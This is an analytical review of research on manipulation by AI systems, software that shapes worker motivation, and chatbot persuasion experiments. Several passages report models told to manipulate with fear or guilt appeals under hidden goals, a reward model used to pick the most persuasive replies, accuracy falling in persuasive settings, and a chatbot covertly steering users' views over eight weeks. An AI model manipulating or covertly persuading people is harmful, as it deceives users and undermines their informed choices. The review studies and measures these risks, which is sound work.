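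Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. Nobody can yet reliably apply a definition that includes intent, but one that leaves it out will count accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random. They conclude that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and that precautions are probably justified.

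Klenk avoids part of the difficulty by separating being manipulated from manipulating. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago were a robot, Othello would have the same complaint about his own beliefs. A machine's mental life matters less on this account, but the account requires a theory of which influences are unjust.

Another option is to blame the designers for carelessness, even if they did not intend to manipulate. This seems enough for most workplace cases. The company chose hours online to measure success, and it could have checked which screens the software favoured. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't reduce its designers' responsibility.

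### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when the way an influence works damages a person's autonomy or the quality of her thinking. Outcome harm comes from what she then believes or does.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system might use sound evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. This is outcome harm without process harm. A fitness coach who shames a client about his body may cause process harm even if the client ends up fitter. The tired worker may be glad of the extra money, and the worker who heard the false figure might not have joined the union anyway. Neither worker is necessarily worse off, but each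 can still complain about how the company treated her.

Distinguishing manipulative tactics from their results helps with testing. Developers cannot predict every result of a conversation, since advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. But they can check before release how often a model invents authority, stirs up fear or leaves out important facts. In Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both tactics and results, and found that models that used manipulative tactics more often were not consistently more successful at influencing people. A test of results alone could therefore miss a model that often uses such tactics but seldom succeeds.

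### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation can never be justified. If an interrogator can trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people would want him to do it. They may still disagree about whether there is anything wrong with the trick. On one view, manipulation is always wrong to some degree, although saving lives can outweigh this. The interrogator should therefore use an honest method if one would work equally well. On another view, manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and in some situations the presumption disappears, leaving no moral reason to prefer honesty.

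Harm can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation, because manipulating people for their own good also seems objectionable. Many philosophers appeal to autonomy instead. But suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away helps her carry out her own decision, yet honest help would still have been better. Sarah Buss points out that the victim of manipulation normally still makes a choice. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence that it does.

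Renzo's explanation fits the union case better. The company relies on the worker's ability to weigh costs and benefits, but arranges what her reasoning will lead to so that it serves the company's purposes. Renzo thinks something similar happens when a manipulator wants to help, because the manipulator still imposes an aim instead of leaving the other person free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

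Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, and she rejects the search for a wrong specific to manipulation. She bases this on examples that Parmer (2024) describes and replies to in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A lawyer chooses an expert witness partly because he is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping that he will take bad risks. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert thinks all four make someone reason worse without doing anything wrong.

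Parmer answers that the police owe a hostage-taker no apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is normally wrong. So a case where manipulation calls for no apology doesn't show that manipulation is normally innocent. He doubts that the sales and courtroom tactics are as clearly acceptable as Gibert believes. Where they are acceptable, he thinks the conventions of a competition can explain why, because those conventions serve goods that the participants share.

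Parmer also questions how Gibert handles a harder example. Molly wants to date Tom, so she truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. She intends Tom, who isn't tall, to conclude wrongly that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that it will be very hard to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

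Gibert's cases show that people who are outmanoeuvred don't always have a grievance, but they transfer poorly to most of the five. A union negotiator expects the company to present its finances selectively and can demand the accounts, but an employee who asks the company chatbot a simple question may not know she is in a negotiation. On Gibert's view, giving the worker the false figure for union dues is wrong because it misleads her. The badly timed offer is harder for Gibert to condemn, because she would first have to show that workers have a right not to receive offers timed for when they are exhausted.

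### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned selling, supplying or using certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

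Process harm alone is therefore not enough for the EU AI Act's ban to apply. Akbulut and colleagues also measured lesser effects, partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, which makes the law broader on intention than several of the philosophical definitions. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an influence need not be hidden.

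The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as relevant. Whether the harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts could decide differently.

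The ban would not cover the coach, which discloses its methods and helps the worker do what she has decided to do. The false claim about union dues comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it is deceptive and directly impairs her ability to make an informed decision. But one worker's delay in joining a union might not count as significant harm. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the assistant told thousands of employees the same thing before a vote on union recognition and they lost pay or protection as a result.

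It is less clear whether the ban covers the one-sided account of the finances. A regulator would have to show that the omission was deceptive, that staff would otherwise have held out for more pay, and that the lost pay was significant. The ban probably doesn't cover the offer to the tired worker if it leads only to one unwanted Saturday at work. It could apply if the system repeatedly pushed exhausted drivers into extra shifts and made serious accidents likely, since harm to other people counts.

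A streak counter that follows a simple fixed rule probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but a system that learned which screens keep each courier online could be one. The ban might then apply if the resulting exhaustion endangered the courier or other road users, though a few late evenings would not be enough.

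## How software shapes motivation at work

A streak counter can keep a courier online without convincing him of anything, because he may not want to lose his streak even if he knows it is worthless. Employers benefited from games like this long before they had software, and the best-known account of how such games work comes from a factory.

### Making out

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy asked why workers work as hard as they do, whereas industrial sociologists had long asked why they don't work harder. He spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory that another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied thirty years earlier. The factory paid by the piece, with extra pay for output above 100 per cent of a set rate. The operators made this a game, which they called "making out". As Minotakis describes it, each operator's target depended on his job, machine and experience.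 Some were satisfied with 125 per cent, while others were in a foul mood if they missed 140, which everyone recognised as the ceiling. Operators disciplined colleagues who went above it, and they competed for the machines that made their targets easier to reach.

Nobody had to persuade the operators that the company was fair. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) quotes Burawoy, a Marxist, admitting that he became absorbed in a game "that I knew to be furthering my exploitation". Nobody forced him to work hard, and he didn't think the extra money explained his devotion. The game relieved the boredom and gave him a sense of achievement. It absorbed him only once he knew he had a chance of making out, which suggests that an impossible target would not have had the same effect.

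Burawoy called the result consent, by which he meant willing cooperation rather than permission. He also claimed that people trying to win a game stop questioning its rules. The operators competed over machines and took the piece rate and the company's right to the profits for granted. If he was right, the game protected the company by keeping workers from questioning these arrangements, without teaching them any doctrine. This claim is harder to establish than the cooperation, because an operator who never mentions profits during a shift may still vote for a strike.

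The factory also had conditions that many workplaces lack. In Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he said this way of organising work was typical of workplaces with strong trade unions, where employers had to win workers' consent because they could not simply coerce them. He later admitted he had not foreseen the political attack on American unions, including President Reagan's dismissal of striking air-traffic controllers in 1981.

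### A hundred small decisions

Ride-hailing drivers work without a shop floor or a foreman. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, drove part-time for Uber for three years and never spoke to an employee of the company. *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), her article based on seven years of research on drivers, argues that the app produces consent through "constant and confined choices".

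The process begins with splitting up the job. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, Cameron describes a ride as a series of tiny tasks. The driver decides whether to accept the request, follow the suggested route and talk to the passenger, and then what rating to give. Each task is small enough for software to manage. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she says a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times.

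Each of these interactions offers a narrow choice. The driver can turn down a ride, for example, but has no manager to talk to about how the company assigns rides. Cameron says the choices are small but real and give drivers a sense of control. Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping to benefit. Others try to game the system by switching the app on and off, moving to busier areas or declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Both groups stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

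A driver in a college town told Cameron that, on the day before Thanksgiving, he waited outside the dormitories and kept declining airport trips until the app offered him $160 for a ride that usually paid $40. His tactic worked, and the company still had a driver on the road when many people wanted to reach the airport.

An earlier study, Cameron's *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), borrowed Burawoy's phrase and distinguished relational games from efficiency games. In a relational game, a driver tries to have good encounters with passengers, perhaps by decorating the car with objects that start conversations. Drivers playing an efficiency game try to earn as much as possible for their time. Some keep detailed spreadsheets of when and where prices rise. Cameron argued that such games can keep people engaged even without the recruitment, training and co-workers that usually make a job meaningful.

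Interviews and first-hand experience are good ways to learn how drivers think about their choices, but they can't show how many extra hours those choices produce. Measuring that would require comparing drivers who earned the same but had different amounts of choice. The games also may not hold people for long. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) cites research that found the typical Uber driver spends less than six months on the platform. The games may therefore better explain why drivers take another ride on a given night than why some stay for years.

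Secret rules also make the effect less stable. Minotakis argues that secret rules and sudden changes in pay frustrate platform workers, especially during disputes with management, so the workers' consent is more precarious than it looks. Cameron once waited in the rain in Washington for three hours without receiving a request, because of a fault that the company acknowledged only the next day. Another driver lost three days' income when the system confused him with someone else. People have little reason to keep playing when they find that the result doesn't depend on what they do.

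### Being one's own boss

Platforms also make promises that workers may or may not believe. The ride-hailing company Lyft has advertised with the line "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you". *Selling the self*, a literature review, uses the term "platform paradox" for the gap between this promise of being your own boss and workers' experience. It attributes the paradox to neo-normative control, in which an organisation directs people by encouraging them to be themselves in ways that serve it.

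One form of this control treats the worker as the product. Customers on freelance sites choose individual workers by their profiles, so workers spend unpaid time polishing those profiles and protecting their ratings. A digital marketer said that a score of 4.2 out of 5 counts as bad. Another form merges work with the rest of life. Parents deliver meals with their children in the van, and one mother described checking her phone for work at the park. Although she could choose her hours, she had less time that was clearly free from work.

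Unlike Akerlof and Kranton's insider, who is loyal to the firm, a driver who sees herself as a business owner works hard for herself. The platform gets her effort without having to earn her loyalty. She may also blame a bad week on her own decisions when a change in the app caused it.

She can choose when to log in, but she may be wrong if she believes she is building a business, because many of the skills she learns are useless elsewhere. Some drivers at airports, for instance, know exactly how long to wait before contacting a passenger who is standing in the wrong place, so that they collect a cancellation fee. Cameron and colleagues also cite figures showing that nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage, and that three in five had lost earnings through technical problems with an app. These figures count against the general promise, but they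 don't show what any particular driver believed about her own pay.

### Tricks in the warehouse

Amazon's warehouses combine tracking software with managers who can dismiss workers. Cheon spent two years following three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them, each from a different warehouse. Scanners record the time between one item and the next, and software turns this into an hourly rate. New pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, are expected to pick more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. One worker said even 99.6 per cent of the required rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse. Another said more than two hours of recorded inactivity meant instant dismissal.

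Workers respond with what they call tricks. A worker with ten copies of the same book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts the whole pile away at once. A picker with a badly spread-out route logs out for five minutes so the system gives it to someone else. Another prints the barcodes and scans them at her cart instead of walking to each shelf to scan. Friends at neighbouring stations cover for each other by stowing an item under the absent person's login, so the software doesn't record a break.

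Cheon and Erickson sort these responses by how far the worker accepts the rules. Most tricks fall under "active consenting-resistance", in which workers deceive the software to reach the target it sets. In the passive version, they quietly break a rule while keeping up their rate, for instance by sitting on a case of water. In the third kind, "non-consenting" resistance, workers avoid work altogether. Some faked their phone's location to clock in before they arrived.

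Burawoy's theory only partly fits the warehouse. It predicts that workers will take pride in beating the system, and the worker who stows ten books at once was proud of his method. But a high recorded rate isn't the same as high output, since a picker who logs out to avoid a bad route leaves it for a colleague. Fear could also explain much of the behaviour. The picker who prints barcodes said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate. Cheon and Erickson follow Burawoy in treating playing the game as consent to its rules, so their categories can't distinguish enjoying a contest from trying to keep a job.

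Amazon's warehouse workers mostly played their games alone and learned their tricks online, whereas Burawoy's operators shared a ceiling on output and enforced it together. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action at Amazon, which they think may be partly due to individual tracking and partly to the company's resistance to unions. Their interviewees came from online forums and were mostly in their twenties, so workers who rarely post about their jobs may see things differently. Wood, in *Algorithmic Management*, notes that most research outside platform work covers warehouses, which makes it risky to apply these findings to offices or hospitals.

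### When workers like the job

Even if games can hide exploitation, a worker's enjoyment isn't necessarily a sign that she has been fooled. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that she had believed the story of a terrible and exploitative gig economy, but that interviewing 63 drivers over five years changed her mind. Drivers told her that they earned more than they had at Walmart or a petrol station, and that they liked showing people their city.

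She now calls driving a "good bad job", one whose attractions mask structural problems such as gaps in insurance while drivers wait for a ride request. "Mask" may be too strong in some cases, because a driver can know about the insurance gaps and still prefer driving to warehouse work. Many drivers are immigrants whose qualifications employers don't recognise, or people returning to work after prison, illness or caring for children. Their poor alternatives are a reason to criticise the labour market, but don't show that the drivers misunderstand their situation.

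Freedom and hardship also occur together in other kinds of platform work. For *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2018) interviewed 107 online freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and surveyed 679. Many valued their independence. A Kenyan writer was glad that nobody yelled at him. Another Kenyan worked out that the monitoring software took a screenshot every ten minutes, which left him nine minutes to do as he liked. The study also found low pay, isolation, irregular hours and exhaustion. The survey sample was not random, but the results give no reason to dismiss the workers' freedom as an illusion.

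Software with game-like features doesn't reliably make people content. In *From Autonomy to Alienation* (2026), 31 male ride-hailing drivers in India said their work stripped them of dignity, though companies had sold it as "be-your-own-boss". *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?* (2023), a systematic review, suggests that people's experience depends partly on how much they need the income. In *How Algorithmic Management Influences Gig Workers' Job Crafting* (2024), workers who experienced the software as game-like tended to look for ways to improve their work, while those who felt restricted by it tended to focus on avoiding losses.

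A better test of deception is whether a worker's satisfaction depends on a false belief. Hoffman and Burks showed that truck drivers were overconfident by comparing the drivers' predictions with the miles they drove. A similar study could ask ride-hailing drivers what they think they earn per hour after fuel and waiting time, show them the true figure, and see whether they still want the job. Those who do are not deceived about their pay, though the app may still exploit a weakness, as the streak counter does.

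### An AI manager that paid less

Workers may also put up with treatment from a machine that they would resent from a person. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 382 Minecraft players in a virtual factory inside the video game. The players first rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. They then had three ten-minute rounds in which to make an iron pickaxe, which can be done in several ways. After each round, a manager rated them on the same scale and paid a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Everyone also received $7.80 for taking part.

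The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The human managers were participants who had finished the training first. One AI manager used rules that people had defined, based on how quickly a worker completed the steps towards a pickaxe. Another used a decision tree, a chain of simple tests, trained on online workers' ratings of gameplay videos. The fourth kind was a human who decided after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation. Workers saw a figure labelled as a human or a robot, and those whose human manager received AI advice saw only a human.

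| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers rating themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | (28 cents, if managers had agreed) |
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI cut bonuses by about 40 per cent compared with human managers, but workers' motivation and perceived fairness did not fall significantly. The decision-tree AI cut bonuses by about 60 per cent, and both fell. So people don't accept whatever a machine decides, but the experiment can't show whether they objected to the size of the cut or to the way the second AI judged them.

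Dong and colleagues attribute the first result to a muted emotional response. Under human managers, workers felt much less fairly treated when their rating was lower than the one they had given themselves. Under the rule-based AI, this drop was considerably smaller. People tend to see an algorithm as objective and without intentions, so they may be less likely to take a low rating as a sign of disrespect. The results for AI-advised human managers support this idea. The AI's recommendations influenced the ratings, but a human delivered them, and a rating below the worker's own reduced felt fairness about as much as it did under unadvised managers.

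The experiment did not measure emotion, however. The paper's abstract presents the muted response as the cause, while its discussion calls it only "one likely explanation". The ratings suggest another. The rule-based AI hardly ever gave the top rating, but it left only 11 per cent of people with nothing, compared with 23 per cent under human managers. Most of its workers got the middle rating, which most people had given themselves. Workers could not talk to one another, so they could not find out that human managers paid more. This could help explain why overall fairness held up, but not why disappointed workers differed less from satisfied ones.

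The amounts were also small. Over three rounds, the average worker earned 87 cents in bonuses from a human manager and 54 cents from the rule-based AI. Including the participation fee, total pay was about 4 per cent lower under the AI ($8.34 rather than $8.67). A warehouse worker who lost 40 per cent of her wages would have much more reason to object, and she would have colleagues to discuss it with.

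The study also did not prove that motivation stayed the same under the rule-based AI. The best estimate was a drop of 0.07, and the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. That range includes the statistically significant drop of 0.14 under the decision-tree AI, so the rule-based AI could have reduced motivation by just as much without the experiment detecting it. The motivation scores came from workers' answers about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice. The participants were young and mostly male, and the session lasted about 40 minutes.

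Even with these limits, the result matters for wages in Akerlof and Kranton's model, because a manager that causes less resentment can cut pay at less cost. Dong and colleagues worry that this would remove one of the ordinary checks on exploitation. They want auditors to examine both whether AI managers' ratings are accurate and whether the managers suppress workers' reactions.

### Experiments with less welcome AI managers

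Other experiments have found that people react worse to software than to a human manager. Dong and colleagues cite Schlund and Zitek (2024), who found that people felt less autonomous and resisted more when an algorithm monitored them than when a human did. They also cite Chun and colleagues (2024), who found that evaluation by algorithm failed to provide respectful treatment and individual attention. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people widely, though not always, associate algorithmic management with unfairness. Some studies report higher productivity under AI management, particularly where workers value consistency or expect human managers to be biased.

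Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, because many experiments describe an AI manager without building one. In one experiment in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants believed that an AI had judged their performance and picked the best player for a bonus, but the choice was random. Such a design can measure reactions to the idea of an AI manager, but not how people respond to the mistakes and habits of a real one. Dong and colleagues suspect that the idea is often more unpleasant than the experience.

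The findings may also be compatible. A low rating from software may hurt a worker less because nobody meant to insult her, but months of such ratings may hurt more because nobody noticed her at all. Amazon's warehouse workers complained of being treated as numbers, and according to two of them, the company's own staff survey includes a question about whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person". A 40-minute game is much better suited to detecting the hurt from one rating than the effect of years without recognition.

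### Badges, praise and AI coaches

Companies can also build points, levels and rewards into their software. Cameron and colleagues call this gamification and distinguish it from the games that workers invent. Uber calls one of its multi-day incentives a "Quest", and one driver said that the experience felt like an addiction and led him to accept Quests that weren't worth the work. The researcher Sarah Mason, who drove for Lyft, sometimes worked more than 50 hours a week to win a bonus for completing a set number of rides. She drove in unsafe conditions and accepted requests that felt dangerous.

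These accounts show that the rewards can strongly influence some people, but they don't measure the average effect. The bonus was also real money, so Mason might have worked the same hours for a payment with no challenge attached. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge a lack of systematic research on how platform work affects working time compared with other kinds of work.

Automated feedback raises the same problem. Platforms turn performance data into badges and compliments, and in some call centres software advises staff on their tone of voice during calls. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* (2026) describes how notifications, ratings and dashboards increasingly replace a supervisor's feedback. The paper did not measure how workers manage their emotions in response, and it says that claims about this should remain theoretical.

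Suppose a call centre buys an AI coach and sales rise by 5 per cent. The coach's encouragement could have raised sales, but so could the better information it gave staff about their calls, the closer monitoring by managers that it made possible, or a good month for the product. To isolate the effect of encouragement, the company would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same information and monitoring, and send encouraging messages to only one of them.

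The company would also have to decide whether to tell staff that the messages came from software. Tong and colleagues (2021) treated using AI feedback and disclosing it as separate influences on employees' performance. An employer can't learn how well an openly automated coach would work from a trial that conceals the source, because staff may give less weight to praise when they know it doesn't express anyone's approval.

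Sales alone would not show whether the workers benefited. The purpose workshop that Ashraf and colleagues studied improved performance and led more people to leave, so a trial that tracked only one of these effects would have been misleading. For an AI coach, the most useful additional measures would be unpaid hours, exhaustion, resignations, and whether workers still wanted the messages after learning what the company had designed them to achieve.

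## How far conversation with AI changes beliefs

Unlike ratings and badges, a chatbot can give workers reasons to change their minds. Experiments published since 2025 have measured how chatbots' arguments affected the opinions of well over 100,000 people. In most of these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot, which often changed their minds. The one long test in everyday use found a much smaller effect. None of the experiments tested an assistant that employees have to use, so the evidence about workplaces is indirect.

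### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns some of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others to a control group that chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average final ratings is an estimate of the persuasive conversation's effect.

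Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide this gap by the standard deviation. Suppose ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, which usually means about two thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations is then 9 points, and an effect of 0.034 is less than 1 point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the larger effect moves someone from the middle of the group to above 64 per cent of it, and the smaller effect moves her to above 51 per cent.

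A shift of 9 points can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides. Some studies therefore also report how many more people ended up supporting the policy.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a model built with ten times as much computing power moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinion, a bigger gap than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

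The researchers' most successful post-training method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The method added less than a point, on average, to the effect of commercial models. Still, an operator without access to the most advanced models could build a persuasive chatbot this way.

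Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. The models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and political party. An employer may know much more about its staff, including their performance reviews and past complaints. The study can't show whether such information would make personalisation more effective.

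Giving people information was more persuasive than psychological techniques such as telling stories or appealing to their moral values. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions.

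Telling a chatbot to persuade with information doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt with American participants and found no overall advantage over a plain prompt. With GPT-4.1, the share of people who took the chatbot's side rose by 12.7 percentage points under the information prompt, compared with 17.1 under the plain one.

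In the *Levers* study, the effect of talking with GPT-4o also faded to between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift after a month.

### Accuracy

The *Levers* study, which relied mostly on another AI model for fact-checking, rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue by giving information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

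Persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly.

Accuracy matters more for conspiracy theories than for policy disputes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but raising it became much harder when the prompt allowed only accurate information. A likely explanation for the difference is that true facts support both sides of most policy disputes, but few support a conspiracy theory.

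Workplace questions are usually more like policy disputes. A company chatbot that reports falling orders but leaves out rising profits would pass a fact-check on every sentence. An accuracy rule would have stopped the lie about union dues, but not this one-sided account of the finances.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

Chen and colleagues tested whether chatbots persuade people more than ordinary campaign material does. Conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest.

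In the minimum wage comparison, a technical fault meant that the people who should have watched a human argue against a $15 minimum wage saw a blank page. The researchers moved them to the control group and used a human result from an earlier experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), in which a video of a human had moved opinion by 9.7 points. After adjusting for differences between the two samples, they estimated the human effect at 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The adjustment can only account for differences that the surveys measured, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the immigration result.

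Even the immigration result compares different formats. The video lasted a minute at most and was not interactive, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns. The result shows that a conversation with AI can be more persuasive than a short advertisement, but it is little evidence of how AI compares with a manager or a shop steward talking to a colleague.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made the fairer comparison by having people and AI systems hold the same kind of typed conversation. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its lead therefore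 seems to come from saying more in the same time, and might shrink in a spoken conversation.

### Actions and manipulative tactics

An employer may care more about whether workers take an extra shift than about what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

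The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with information was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The best strategy for getting signatures let the chatbot mix all the techniques, including getting people to plan the action and asking for small commitments first. The study found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but it compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

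Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. So chatbots may be good at getting willing people to act, at least when acting takes little effort or money. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the effect on donations was only 8 pence per person in the first study.

Manipulative tactics did not reliably increase either kind of effect. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal on public policy, investments or health supplements. They told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

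In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent otherwise. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures. Results also differed between countries, most of all in India, so a test in one country may not predict the effect in another.

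Beliefs changed less in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged other groups. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the resistance.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments ensured that participants had the persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world, and that nobody has found evidence of it there. The absence of evidence is a weak argument on its own, because an operator that persuades people covertly has no reason to publish its results. Velez and colleagues provided better evidence by running such an operation themselves.

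In a field experiment on universal basic income, 1,422 American voters used a version of the researchers' chatbot that covertly argued against their view. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only briefly. Another 1,738 used an ordinary version, and 632 of them also had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone had used the researchers' chatbot for about four weeks beforehand. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

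They chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. In tests beforehand, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The small covert effect was therefore not due to the models being unable to persuade people.

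| Compared with people who had no persuasion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rated as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 higher | 1.55 higher |
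| Rated as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 higher | 1.28 higher |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support for the payment was not distinguishable from it. The table's comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later, while the covert effect had weeks to wear off. They cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long each effect lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those in the *Levers* study, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

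Although the chatbot was discreet, the covert group rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would probably also lose more users.

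### Why more exposure did not bring more persuasion

In the covert group, 40 per cent of people never saw basic income mentioned, and some others saw it mentioned without an argument. The version meant to argue against basic income often conceded its benefits first. Only about half of the people who completed the final survey had seen an argument for the assigned side. If the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who saw such an argument was about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations. This is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the fact that many people saw no such argument explains only part of the difference between the two.

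Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who heard the argument more often changed their views more. People who often discuss the economy differ from those who don't, so comparing them directly would have been misleading. The researchers instead replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

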